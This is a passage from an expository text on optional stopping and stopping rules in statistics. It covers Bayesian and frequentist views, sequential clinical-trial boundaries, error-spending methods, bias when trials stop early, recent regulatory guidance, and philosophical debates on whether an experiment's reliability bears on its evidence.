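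Savage accepted much of this. He said his actual prejudice against values near zero was often weaker than the simple prior implied. But he saw no sense in giving up an unsuitable prior in favour of p-values, which conflict with the likelihood principle and so are not compatible with any prior.

This reply will persuade people who already think a sound analysis has to correspond to some prior, but Cox's question about consistency did not assume that. His objection also has a practical side, because the shape of the prior near zero matters most in very long experiments, the kind a persistent experimenter is likely to run. If Good is right that a simplified prior may suit a short experiment but not a long one, a Bayesian has a reason to consider the likely sample size when choosing a prior.

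### An average over the prior

The general limit gives a frequentist guarantee when the true hypothesis is simple, such as a mean of exactly zero. When the true hypothesis is composite, the limit holds only on average over the prior, and misleading results can be much more common for some of the values the hypothesis allows.

A small change to Savage's urn shows the difference. Suppose the urn could also hold two red balls and two black. If it is not mostly red, the Bayesian thinks there is a 99 percent probability that it is mostly black and a 1 percent probability that it is evenly mixed. The experimenter wants a Bayes factor of at least 10 for "mostly red" against these two possibilities together. If "mostly red" is false, the general limit on the experimenter's chance of success is 10 percent.

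The experimenter still needs to get at least three red balls ahead. If the urn is mostly black, this happens at most one time in 27. If it is evenly mixed, this happens within 23 draws about 54 percent of the time. Whenever the experimenter gets three ahead, the Bayes factor is above 10. The prior-weighted average chance of misleading evidence stays below 5 percent because the Bayesian considered the mixed urn so improbable, but the chance is better than even if the urn is actually mixed.

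A subjective Bayesian can accept this, since errors are frequent only in cases they considered very unlikely. It is less reassuring when the prior is chosen by convention, as with the default priors now common in psychology.

### When even the average fails

All of these limits assume countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some theories of subjective probability require this only for finite lists. Savage defined probability this way in his lecture, and he used such finitely additive probabilities to defend flat priors against the charge that they aren't probabilities.

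Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed that foregone conclusions are possible with these weaker probabilities. Their example, from the probabilist Lester Dubins, needs only one observation, a positive whole number n. Suppose a hypothesis H has a prior probability of 0.5. If H is true, n has probability 1/2ⁿ, like the number of tosses a fair coin needs to produce its first head. If H is false, every positive whole number is equally probable, so each has probability zero, although the probability of getting some whole number is 1. Finite additivity allows this, but countable additivity does not, because an infinite list of zeros adds up to zero.

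Suppose the number is 7. It had probability 1/128 if H is true and zero if H is false, so Bayes' theorem gives H a posterior probability of 1. The same happens with any other number. Before looking, the Bayesian gives H a probability of 1/2, yet knows that looking will make them certain that H is true. Savage's "under any interpretation" was therefore too strong, even by his own definition of probability.

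Such a Bayesian might also pay not to see the number, because after seeing it they would bet on H at any odds, and they now expect that they would lose half of those bets.

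## How clinical trials plan for early stopping

When Peter Armitage questioned Savage about foregone conclusions in 1959, he was already advising doctors on trials that could stop as soon as the results were clear enough. Doctors can't ignore the results until the planned end of a trial, because half the patients may be getting the worse treatment. In *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, Armitage (2013) explained that if a trial stops too early, its result may be too imprecise to settle anything, yet doctors may refuse to run another because some patients would have to take the treatment that looks worse. He also noted that if a trial stops too late, too many patients have already taken the worse treatment.

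### Armitage's plans and Anscombe's objection

Armitage learned sequential methods during the Second World War, in a group under George Barnard that worked on the inspection of fuses and other munitions. In 1947 he joined the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill's unit in London. Hill asked him to work out what would have happened if completed trials had used sequential plans. The plans would have reached the same conclusions with fewer patients, mostly in trials that had found a significant difference.

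In the simplest of Armitage's plans, doctors pair patients, randomly choose which member of each pair gets which treatment, and record which treatment does better. They plot the running score on a chart, and the trial ends when the score crosses a boundary. Armitage placed the boundaries so that a trial would rarely pick a winner between equally good treatments but would quickly pick one if the treatments were very unequal. Unlike Wald's test, his "restricted" plans had a maximum number of pairs. Doctors used them in the late 1950s to test cough suppressants and treatments for ulcerative colitis and high blood pressure.

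In 1954, Francis Anscombe warned about "sampling to reach a foregone conclusion", but he had changed his mind by 1963, when he reviewed Armitage's book *Sequential Medical Trials*. He called sequential analysis "a hoax" and wrote that experimenters should feel "entirely uninhibited" about changing the stopping rule during a trial, because only the actual observations matter to the interpretation.

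Anscombe wanted to decide when to stop a trial by the harm to patients instead of by error rates. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson et al., 2017) describes his model, in which a fixed number of patients will each receive one of two treatments. Some take part in the trial, and the rest get whichever treatment looks better at the end. The best stopping rule is the one that does the most good for all the patients combined.

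Suppose there are 10,000 patients, and one treatment cures 60 percent while the other cures 50 percent, but nobody knows which is which. A trial with 200 patients gives 100 of them the worse treatment, which costs 10 cures on average. It also has about a 7.7 percent chance of picking the wrong treatment for the other 9,800 patients, which would cost 980 cures. The average total loss is about 85 cures. A trial with 600 patients loses about 36, and one with 2,000 loses about 100. But if a million patients need treatment, the 600-patient trial loses about 700 cures and the 2,000-patient trial still loses only about 100. How much evidence to collect depends on how many people are waiting for the answer. (Anscombe's version is Bayesian, so it averages over the possible differences between the treatments, and it decides as the results come in.)

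Armitage replied in the same year. He doubted that turning researchers' vague prior beliefs into numbers would help scientific communication, and he thought the trials that Anscombe's theory required were too large for the available resources. The theory also implied that a trial should sometimes keep recruiting after a difference of three or four standard errors had appeared, when, Armitage wrote, "the pressure to stop the trial would be overwhelming".

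This last point is a serious problem for Anscombe's model, which gives trial patients and future patients equal weight, while doctors usually think they owe more to the patient in front of them. But it does little to defend error rates, since a Bayesian could give extra weight to the patients in the trial. Armitage's point about communication is a better defence, because readers can check a design's error rate without accepting anyone's prior.

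### Looking at the data in groups

Armitage's early plans assumed an analysis after every patient or pair, which suited a small trial run by one doctor. By the 1970s, many trials involved several hospitals, and a monitoring committee met every few months to review the data. Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials*, argued that fixed sample sizes were ethically unjustified but that fully sequential designs were often impractical. He proposed dividing the patients into equal groups and testing the accumulated data after each group.

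Write Z\*(1) for the test statistic from the first group alone, Z\*(2) for the second group alone, and so on. If the treatments are equally good, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The statistic for all the data up to the kth look is

Z(k) = [Z\*(1) + Z\*(2) + … + Z\*(k)] / √k

The trial stops and rejects the null hypothesis if the absolute value of Z(k) reaches a critical value. Using the usual critical value of 1.96 at each of five looks would give a type I error rate of 14.2 percent, so the critical values have to be higher.

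Pocock used the same critical value at every look, which is 2.41 for five looks and an overall error rate of 5 percent. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a critical value that falls as the data accumulate. For five looks, it is 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k. Multiplying by √k shows that the sum of the group statistics has to reach 4.56 at every look, which is very hard with the first group alone. The table's critical values come from Lan and DeMets's *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (1983), and the corresponding p-values come from the online chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

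| Look | Pocock: critical value | Pocock: p-value needed | O'Brien–Fleming: critical value | O'Brien–Fleming: p-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 2.63 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 2.28 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 2.04 | 0.0417 |

Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early than O'Brien and Fleming's does, but harder to reject the null hypothesis at the end. O'Brien and Fleming's final critical value is close to 1.96, so their design needs few more patients than a trial with a single analysis.

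The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients, used the O'Brien–Fleming boundary with seven planned looks. At the sixth look, the test statistic was 2.82, above the critical value of 2.23. DeMets and Lan (1994) recount in *Interim Analysis* that the monitoring board didn't stop the trial automatically. The drug clearly reduced deaths over three years, but if the trial stopped, it wouldn't show whether the drug still helped after five. After considerable discussion, the board decided that the results had to be made public, and the trial ended almost a year early.

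Armitage served on the board that oversaw Concorde, an Anglo-French trial of the drug zidovudine for HIV infection. A similar American trial had stopped early because fewer patients were getting worse with treatment than without it. Concorde's results so far showed the same trend, but the board chose to continue because it suspected that the benefit might disappear with longer follow-up. Later analyses justified this concern.

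### Spending the error rate

The methods of Pocock and of O'Brien and Fleming require a fixed number of looks at the data, with equal amounts of new data between them. But boards meet when their members are available, and the propranolol board's meetings didn't divide the deaths into equal groups. The board might also have wanted an extra meeting a month after the sixth. Lan and DeMets devised a method that allows the number and timing of looks to vary.

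They treat the 5 percent error rate as a budget. Before the trial, the statisticians choose a function that sets how much of the budget the trial may have spent by the time it has collected a given fraction t of its planned information. For a trial that measures survival, t is roughly the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. The critical values then follow one at a time:

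1. At the first look, choose the critical value so that the chance of crossing it, if the null hypothesis is true, equals the amount the function allows by then.
2. At the second look, choose the value so that the chance of crossing now, having not crossed before, equals the additional amount allowed since the first look.
3. Continue in the same way until t reaches 1 and the trial has spent the whole 5 percent.

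Each critical value depends on when the board has looked so far, but not on when it will look again.

Lan and DeMets gave one function that approximates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary and another that approximates Pocock's. With an error rate of α in one direction, these are:

O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Pocock type: α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the value that the variable exceeds with probability α/2. A two-sided 5 percent test uses α = 0.025 in each direction, so z is about 2.24.

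The O'Brien–Fleming formula comes from imagining that someone watches the sum of the results continuously. Once the sum has reached a fixed level, it is equally likely to be above or below that level at any later time. The chance that it has reached the level by time t is therefore twice the chance that it is above the level at t.

Pocock's constant boundary has no equivalent formula, because a Z monitored continuously from the start is certain to cross any constant. Lan and DeMets instead chose a simple function that gives critical values close to Pocock's. The next table shows the budget spent in both directions combined and the critical values for five equally spaced looks.

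| Information collected | O'Brien–Fleming type: error spent | Critical value | Pocock type: error spent | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0001% | 4.90 | 1.5% | 2.44 |
| 40% | 0.08% | 3.35 | 2.6% | 2.43 |
| 60% | 0.8% | 2.68 | 3.5% | 2.41 |
| 80% | 2.4% | 2.29 | 4.3% | 2.40 |
| 100% | 5.0% | 2.03 | 5.0% | 2.39 |

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs for irregular heartbeat, showed why it is useful to let a trial's board review the data at unscheduled times. The board found that the drugs were unexpectedly harmful and stopped the trial after less than 10 percent of the expected deaths and other events had occurred.

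The method has a loophole, because a board could start looking at the data more often when the results get close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that, with the usual spending functions, even a board that more than doubles the frequency of its looks in response to a strong trend has very little effect on the error rate. But they cite work by Michael Proschan and colleagues showing that someone who tries hard enough to abuse a spending function can double the error rate.

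Error spending doesn't make a trial anytime-valid, because the timing of the looks should not depend on the results, and none of the 5 percent error limit is left for further looks once the trial has collected all its planned information. The limit covers every look up to that point, so the board may stop at any of them for any reason, provided it rejects the null hypothesis only if the statistic has crossed the boundary. It may also continue after a crossing.

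### Same patients, different verdicts

Suppose two trials each look at their data five times, one using Pocock's boundary and the other O'Brien and Fleming's, and both get the same results from the same sequence of patients. The five groups of patients give test statistics of 1.00, 0.90, 1.10, 0.90 and 1.02, so the cumulative Z at each look is 1.00, 1.34, 1.73, 1.95 and 2.20. Neither trial stops early. At the fifth look, the O'Brien–Fleming trial rejects the null hypothesis because 2.20 is above 2.04, but the Pocock trial does not because 2.20 is below 2.41.

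A likelihoodist gets the same answer from both. For example, in either case the data are about 11 times as probable if the group statistics average 1 as if they average 0.

Someone who accepts the stopping rule principle will find the two verdicts absurd. Both boards checked the data at the same times, saw the same numbers and made the same decisions to continue. The trials differ only in what the boards would have done with other results. If the first group's statistic had been 2.5, for instance, the Pocock trial would have stopped and the other would have continued. Anscombe objected to making the interpretation depend on "what might have been observed but wasn't".

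An error statistician attributes the higher final value to the extra chances to reject. The Pocock trial was much more likely to reject a true null hypothesis at the first three looks, so less of its 5 percent error rate is left for the end. If it used 2.41 for the first four looks and then 2.04 for the last, its total error rate would be above 5 percent. Mayo, in *Lucien Le Cam* (2013), accepts repeated tests on condition that "a penalty must be paid for perseverance".

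This explains why a board can't have lenient boundaries both early and at the end while keeping the same error rate. It's less clear that the early looks should make a doctor reading the Pocock trial more doubtful about the drug, since none of them stopped the trial. The error statistician can answer that those looks count toward the error rate whatever their results. But the error rate describes the trial's procedure, and the doctor wants to know about the drug. With the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the practical disagreement is small, because the verdict differs from that of a single-look trial only if the final Z is between 1.96 and 2.04.

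### Estimates from trials that stop early

A trial that stops early may overestimate a treatment's benefit even if it controls its error rate. It is more likely to stop early when chance has made the treatment look better than it is, and there are then no results from later patients to correct the estimate.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 3 points on average, and each half of a trial estimates this with a standard error of 2 points. With two looks at the data, Pocock's critical value is 2.18 standard errors, so the trial stops halfway if the estimate is at least 4.36 points. Of 1,000 such trials, about 248 stop early, and their estimates average 5.55 points. The other 752 continue to the end, and their final estimates average 2.58 points, because their first-half estimates were all below 4.36.

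By Wald's equation, the results of all patients across such trials still average 3 points. So the estimates from early-stopped trials are too large on average, those from completed trials are too small, and the errors cancel when each trial is weighted by its size.

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, measured the difference in real trials. They matched 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but hadn't stopped early. Reviewers who couldn't see the results judged whether the trials were similar enough. For each question, the researchers compared the trials' relative risks (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it).

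On average, the relative risk in the truncated trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If a treatment reduced risk by 20 percent in completed trials, it would typically appear to reduce risk by about 43 percent in truncated ones. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit. The gap was largest when a truncated trial had recorded fewer than 500 outcome events such as deaths or heart attacks. Once the researchers allowed for the number of events, the gap did not differ significantly between trials that had used a formal stopping rule and those that had not.

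Several statisticians objected to the comparison. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, pointed out that a trial's own results determine which group it ends up in. They likened this to a trial in which researchers wait to see which patients do well and then assign those patients to the experimental treatment. In a separate letter, Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes argued that including trials stopped early doesn't meaningfully bias an average over all trials, but leaving them out does.

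The blood pressure example supports these objections. The early-stopped trials' average estimate is more than twice that of the completed trials, but only 1.85 times the true effect. The overestimate comes from selecting trials with high results, and it is just as large when no trial stops early. If 1,000 trials had planned from the start to recruit only half as many patients, about 248 of them would have produced estimates of at least 4.36 points, and those estimates would also have averaged 5.55.

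Bassler and two colleagues replied that a comparison with all trials, including the truncated ones, still gave a ratio of 0.85. They also doubted that real trials behave like simulated ones. Journals may be less likely to publish unfavourable trials, and an apparent early success may discourage further trials that could correct it. They thought the true ratio was probably between 0.71 and 0.85. Either way, a doctor who has only the truncated trial should expect the real benefit to be smaller than the published estimate.

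The critics mostly agreed with that advice. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming wrote that statisticians can already adjust estimates for early stopping, though trial reports don't include adjusted estimates often enough. They thought it would be seriously unethical to keep assigning patients to an inferior treatment for a life-threatening disease to get a more precise estimate. Bassler and his colleagues answered that until researchers emphasize adjusted estimates, stopping a trial after few events is itself ethically problematic when doctors need to weigh the benefit against serious harms or costs.

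The dispute over stopping rules also affects how to adjust the estimate from a trial that stopped early. A frequentist correction for bias depends on when the trial could have stopped. Goodman and his co-authors preferred to shrink implausibly large estimates towards the modest effects that most treatments have, as a Bayesian prior does. With the same prior, a very large estimate from a small trial shrinks by the same amount whether the trial stopped early or reached its planned size.

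### What regulators ask for

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, endorsed a draft guideline on adaptive trials for public comment on 25 June 2025. An adaptive trial can change in planned ways in response to interim data, including by stopping early. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the draft that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). Patra and Jha, whose review covers work up to October 2026, still describe the guideline as a draft. Existing regional guidance remains valid until ICH agrees on a final version. In the United States, this includes the FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs.

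Under the draft, companies should specify before the trial starts the number and timing of interim analyses, the statistical methods, and the expected rule for acting on the results. The draft considers criteria for stopping early for efficacy necessary to control the type I error rate. It also warns that stopping early can bias estimates and leave too little information about safety. It generally recommends methods that remain valid if the monitoring committee departs from the expected rule, for example because of an unexpected side effect. The same principles apply to frequentist and Bayesian trials.

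In January 2026, the FDA also published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which it summarized in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026). It covers trials whose main conclusion about a drug's effectiveness or safety rests on a Bayesian analysis. The FDA expects such methods to be especially useful for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to recruit. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) says that companies need to justify their priors, define success explicitly and evaluate the design's operating characteristics in advance. These measure how the design would perform over many trials, such as how often it would declare an ineffective drug successful.

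A Bayesian company therefore still has to take its planned looks into account. Suppose it uses a flat prior and will declare success if the probability that the drug is beneficial reaches 97.5 percent at any of five looks, which is equivalent to Z reaching 1.96. If the drug has no effect, the company has about a 7 percent chance of declaring success, compared with 2.5 percent for a single look. It can bring that chance back to about 2.5 percent by requiring a probability of 99.2 percent, which corresponds to Pocock's 2.41. The number of planned looks changes the posterior probability the company should require, but not the one it calculates from a given set of data.

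## Whether the reliability of an experiment is part of its evidence

A regulator can reject a trial design that would often mislead without deciding how to interpret the data from a finished trial. Since the 1990s, philosophers have argued over whether an experiment's tendency to mislead also weakens the evidence its data provide.

### Severe tests

In her 1996 book *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Mayo argued that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test. In a sentence Fletcher quotes, she describes such a test as "highly capable of probing the ways in which H can err", where H is the claim. The data must fit the claim, and the test must have been likely to produce a worse fit if the claim were false.

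Trying until success does badly by this standard. Suppose an experimenter has 100 normal observations with a Z of 1.96 and concludes that the true mean isn't zero. Sprenger (2009) notes in *Evidence and Experimental Design in Sequential Trials* that the severity for a claim like this equals one minus the p-value. If the plan was to take 100 observations, the severity is 0.95. If the experimenter tested after every observation and first got a significant result on the 100th, the p-value is 0.374 and the severity drops to about 0.63.

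In 2001, Mayo and the philosopher Michael Kruse returned to Armitage's example of the persistent experimenter. They were less concerned that error is certain in the extreme case than that "ignoring stopping rules can lead to a high probability of error", which the analysis then fails to reflect. Someone who gives up after 50 looks still has a 32 percent chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. The limits on how often a Bayesian posterior can mislead therefore don't fully answer their objection.

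I. J. Good liked to say that optional stopping lets frequentists cheat but not Bayesians. In *Who is allowed to cheat*, Mayo recalls asking him why the lesson wasn't instead that "the Bayesian is allowed to cheat", since error statisticians have to report the overall significance level, while a Bayesian may ignore how many times the experimenter tried. She says Good replied that he had never thought of it that way.

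### Plans and temptations

An error statistician has to decide which possible outcomes count. In a recent book chapter, "Do you like the likelihood principle?", the statistician Roderick Little discusses optional stopping and cites passages in which Berger and Wolpert make this task look hopeless. A researcher stops with a significant result but might have collected more data if it had been disappointing, perhaps depending on whether a grant came through. Berger and Wolpert suggest that a frequentist would then have to account for the chance of getting the grant when calculating the p-value.

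Mayo called this "crazy" in her 2025 reply, *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)*. She wrote that a researcher who planned on 100 observations and got a p-value of 0.02 is right to report 0.02. A researcher who admits to being tempted to continue may deserve a stricter audit in future, but the temptation doesn't change this result. She added that the same reasoning would spoil every trial with a main outcome chosen in advance, since any researcher might have searched through subgroups after a disappointing result.

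A definite plan to continue is harder to dismiss. Suppose Z is 2.1 after 100 observations, which gives an ordinary p-value of 0.036, and the researcher had planned to collect another 100 if the first batch wasn't significant. Under Pocock's boundary for two looks, Z has to reach 2.18, so the researcher can't reject the null hypothesis, even though the second batch was never collected. Under Mayo's rule, the p-value at the first look is still 0.036, because the rule adds up the chances of a significant result only as far as the look at which the experiment stopped. But a p-value at the second look would include the 5 percent chance of a significant result at the first, so it could never fall below 5 percent.

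Both methods keep the type I error rate at 5 percent, yet they give different results for the same 100 observations. Mayo's rule answers the objection about the grant, because nothing after the stopping point enters the calculation. But one reader of her post pointed out that a p-value always depends on what the researchers would have done with different data, and it still depends on what they would have done at the earlier looks. To report 0.374 rather than 0.05 at the 100th observation, an analyst has to know that the experimenter would have stopped at the 30th if the result had been significant then.

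### Royall's three questions

The biostatistician Richard Royall gave the best-known likelihoodist answer in his 1997 book *Statistical Evidence*. He separated the question of how to interpret data as evidence from the questions of what to believe and what to do.

Suppose a medical test comes out positive for 95 percent of people with a disease and 2 percent of people without it. A positive result favours the disease by a likelihood ratio of 47.5. If only one person in 1,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 4.5 percent chance of having it. A doctor might start treatment anyway if it is cheap and harmless. Royall held that the likelihood ratio alone measures the evidence, a principle the philosopher Ian Hacking called the law of likelihood in 1965.

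Royall used error rates in planning experiments. He treated a ratio of 8 as fairly strong evidence and 32 as strong, and asked how often an experiment would produce such a ratio in favour of a false hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a ratio of k or more in favour of a rival fixed in advance is at most 1/k. Ville's inequality gives this limit, which Gandenberger (2017) calls the "universal bound" in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*. The limit is 12.5 percent for a ratio of 8 and about 3.1 percent for a ratio of 32.

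The stopping rule does affect how close an experiment comes to the limit. With normal observations and a fixed sample size, the chance of a misleading ratio of 8 or more never exceeds 2.1 percent, whatever the sample size and the rival mean. An experimenter who samples until the ratio reaches 8 can bring the chance close to the limit of 12.5 percent.

### A rival chosen to fit

The 1/k limit does not protect anyone who chooses the rival after seeing the data. An experimenter who samples until Z reaches 1.96 can always pick a rival, the sample mean, that beats a true mean of zero by 6.8 to 1. For any Z, the ratio in favour of the sample mean is

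exp(Z²/2)

Waiting for a Z of 2.04 therefore guarantees a ratio of 8, and waiting for 2.63 guarantees 32. Mayo (2012), in *StatSci and PhilSci*, regards searching for the best-fitting hypothesis as the same problem as optional stopping.

Royall discussed a simple version with playing cards. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking pack and turns over the ace of diamonds. That card is 52 times as probable if the pack consists of 52 aces of diamonds as if the pack is normal. Whatever card comes up, the evidence favors a trick pack of 52 copies of that card over a normal pack by 52 to 1. Royall accepted the ratio but said it was no reason to believe in the trick pack, which was very improbable to begin with.

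In the card example, naming the rival in advance also limits how often the evidence misleads. A normal pack produces the ace of diamonds one time in 52, so a person who names that trick pack before the draw gets misleading evidence one time in 52, which is exactly the 1/k limit, but a person who names the pack after seeing the card gets misleading evidence every time. If the rival is "some trick pack or other", with all 52 kinds equally credible, we average one ratio of 52 with 51 ratios of zero and get 1, so the card is no evidence either way.

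The likelihoodist seems right, at least, that a rival hypothesis chosen after the draw can still count. The probability of drawing the ace of diamonds from a deck of 52 aces of diamonds doesn't depend on when anybody thought of the hypothesis. It would be odd if the same comparison were evidence for someone who had guessed beforehand but not for a bystander.

But the ratio of 6.8 applies only to one particular mean, such as 0.196 after 100 observations, whereas most researchers who test for an effect want to know about the composite hypothesis that the mean isn't zero. If we average over possible means, weighting them by a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the ratio falls to 0.67 after 100 observations and 0.07 after 10,000, so the data favour zero. Royall declined to average because the weights amount to a prior.

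This is a problem for likelihoodists' ordinary practice. They often report an interval containing every value that no rival beats by a likelihood ratio of more than 8 to 1. For normal observations with standard deviation 1, the interval is x̄ₙ ± 2.04/√n, so an experimenter who waits until Z passes 2.04 is certain to produce an interval that excludes a true mean of zero. Each comparison behind the interval is correct, but a reader who treats the interval as a list of the plausible means will be misled. One remedy that needs no prior is to use the first 100 observations to choose a rival and only the later ones to test it. The 1/k limit then applies to the later observations.

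### Fletcher's two criteria

The Bayesian philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach remarked that a replication doesn't need to match the colour of the experimenter's shoes, and asked for an independent reason to treat the stopping rule differently. Fletcher (2019), in *Stopping rules as experimental design*, replied that having no reason to count the rule is not a reason to exclude it. In 2023 he proposed reliability as a reason to count it, and tried to define reliability in terms that Bayesians and likelihoodists could accept.

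For any measure of evidence, we can calculate the chance that an experiment will support a false hypothesis and the chance that it will fail to support a true one. Fletcher proposes a minimum standard, under which both chances must stay below some limit. He also proposes a comparative standard, under which two experiments can't provide equal evidence from the same data if their chances of misleading differ by too much. He has no general rule for setting the limits and thinks they depend on the measure, the experiments and what is at stake.

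His example uses fruit flies again. The proportion of white-eyed flies is either 0.5 or 0.6, so each white-eyed fly multiplies the likelihood ratio for 0.6 by 1.2 and each red-eyed fly multiplies it by 0.8. A biologist stops as soon as the data favour 0.6 even slightly, or after seven flies if they never do. The table shows how the experiment can end in favour of 0.6 when the true proportion is 0.5.

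| Flies caught | Possible sequences | Probability | Likelihood ratio for 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/16 | 1.11 |
| 7 | 5 | 5/128 | 1.06 |

The probabilities add up to 93/128, or about 0.73. A biologist who catches one fly gets a result favouring the false value of 0.6 only half the time. If the minimum standard requires at least a 50 percent chance of avoiding false support, the first biologist's experiment fails because its chance is about 27 percent.

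Now suppose that each biologist catches one white-eyed fly and stops. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, but their plans differ in reliability. Fletcher considers a tolerance of 0.25 for the comparative standard. The difference between 0.73 and 0.5 is within that tolerance, but the difference in how often the plans support 0.6 when it is true exceeds it, at about 85 percent for the biologist who can continue and 60 percent for the other. The biologist who can continue therefore breaks the standard because that plan is better at detecting a true hypothesis.

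A likelihoodist will point out that, as the last column of the table shows, the experiment usually favours 0.6 but never by more than 1.2 to 1, which is hardly evidence at all. If we count only ratios of 8 or more as support, no stopping rule can raise the chance of false support above 12.5 percent. A likelihoodist with two fixed hypotheses therefore meets that half of the minimum standard automatically.

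The example also doesn't quite fit Fletcher's comparative standard. He defines the standard in terms of the degree of support the experiments found, here a ratio of 1.2, but he calculates his figures for any support at all. Under both plans, the chance of a ratio of at least 1.2 is 50 percent if the proportion is 0.5 and 60 percent if it is 0.6, and neither plan can produce a higher ratio.

Fletcher's case is stronger when the rival hypothesis is the one that best fits the data. If the true mean is zero, an experimenter who waits for a Z of 2.04 always reports a likelihood ratio of 8 against it, while one with a fixed sample size gets a ratio that high only about 4 percent of the time. If both end up with the same data, a likelihoodist who reports the best-fitting rival has to treat them alike, despite the large difference in reliability.

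Fletcher wants to show that committed defenders of the stopping rule principle must deny that reliability has even a minimal bearing on evidence, though he doesn't expect to convert them. This charge seems fair to a likelihoodist who doesn't name the rival hypothesis in advance, but too harsh on one who does, because a large likelihood ratio can then mislead only rarely.

### Reliability as a matter of design

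Backe (1999), in *The Likelihood Principle and the Reliability of Experiments*, accepts that reliability matters, but only before the experiment. He defines it as a measure of how well a proposed procedure should discriminate between hypotheses, and argues that some plans for optional stopping are unacceptable to Bayesians as well as frequentists. Fletcher objects that advice against such plans does not help a reader who already has the results of an experiment that used one.

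Sprenger makes the same distinction between planning and interpretation. He thinks a measure of evidence should be immune to manipulation once the data are in, and that a p-value isn't. In his example, a researcher plans 46 trials, gets 29 successes and finds a p-value of 0.052. The researcher can then pretend that the plan was to stop at the 17th failure and report 0.036 without altering any data.

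Whether or not Fletcher is right that scientists can check such reports, an experimenter can manipulate likelihood ratios too, without lying, by continuing to sample and then choosing a rival hypothesis that fits the data. Sprenger's standard of immunity therefore favours likelihood ratios only if something prevents the experimenter from choosing the rival afterwards.

The distinction between planning and interpretation also doesn't answer Mayo by itself, because she intends severity as a way of assessing finished experiments. Someone who denies that severity should be used this way needs an argument about evidence, such as Royall's or Birnbaum's.

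### A Bayesian measure that depends on the rule

The philosopher Daniel Steel showed in 2003 that Bayesians can let the stopping rule affect how strongly data support a hypothesis. Fletcher, following Steel, explains that the stopping rule principle holds for any Bayesian measure of support that depends only on the prior and posterior probabilities of the hypothesis. But some measures also depend on how probable the data were. Robert Nozick, for example, proposed measuring support as the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true minus their probability if it is false.

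We can apply Nozick's measure to θ = 3/4 against θ = 1/2 for the two biologists, who each have nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones. The plan to catch 12 flies gives 0.258 − 0.054, or about 0.204. The plan to stop at the third red-eyed fly gives 0.0645 − 0.0134, or about 0.051, so the stopping rule now makes a fourfold difference.

Steel acknowledged that anyone who adopts such a measure must give up two principles that Bayesians find useful. The measure can also give awkward results, as it does for the flies. The 12-fly plan scores four times as high only because it allows four times as many orders. If the biologists report the order in which they caught the flies, both plans score about 0.0009, even though the order carries no information about θ. A biologist who rolls a die after every catch and stops on a six scores about one forty-fifth of that, while one who stops as soon as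 the results look good gets the full 0.0009.

A Bayesian who switches to this measure would therefore penalise an experiment for a harmless die but not for the experimenter's persistence. More generally, Fletcher sees no guarantee that a Bayesian measure will respond to differences in reliability, even when it depends on outcomes that did not occur.

### What the choice of rule reveals

Berger and Wolpert suggested that a Bayesian might treat a persistent experimenter's choice of stopping rule as a hint that the null hypothesis is true. In *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference*, Steele (2013) uses this idea to explain why optional stopping seems to matter. An experimenter who insists on sampling until the result is favourable gives readers information about their beliefs or motives. Steele argues that people mistakenly extend their suspicion to cases where the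 rule gives no such information.

To support this, Steele describes a scientist who collects data for their own use to decide between two simple hypotheses. Each observation carries a fixed loss, as does a wrong conclusion. The plan with the lowest expected loss is to stop once the data favor one hypothesis strongly enough over the other. She thinks nobody looking at this case would feel that the stopping rule affects the evidence.

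Fletcher doesn't share her intuition, and he raises three other objections. First, if the choice of rule reveals something about the hypothesis, the rule is informative, and the stopping rule principle doesn't apply to it. Second, a single example can't show that the worry never arises with noninformative rules. Third, the scientist's plan wasn't likely to favour one hypothesis regardless of the truth, so it isn't much like the persistent experimenter's.

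Mayo and Kruse question whether an experimenter's persistence is a hint in the direction Steele needs. They ask why we shouldn't take an experimenter's determination to get evidence against the null hypothesis "as a sign that the null is false". Someone who knows an effect is real may persist to convince everyone else. A reader who knows nothing else about the experimenter can't tell which way to adjust for the persistence.

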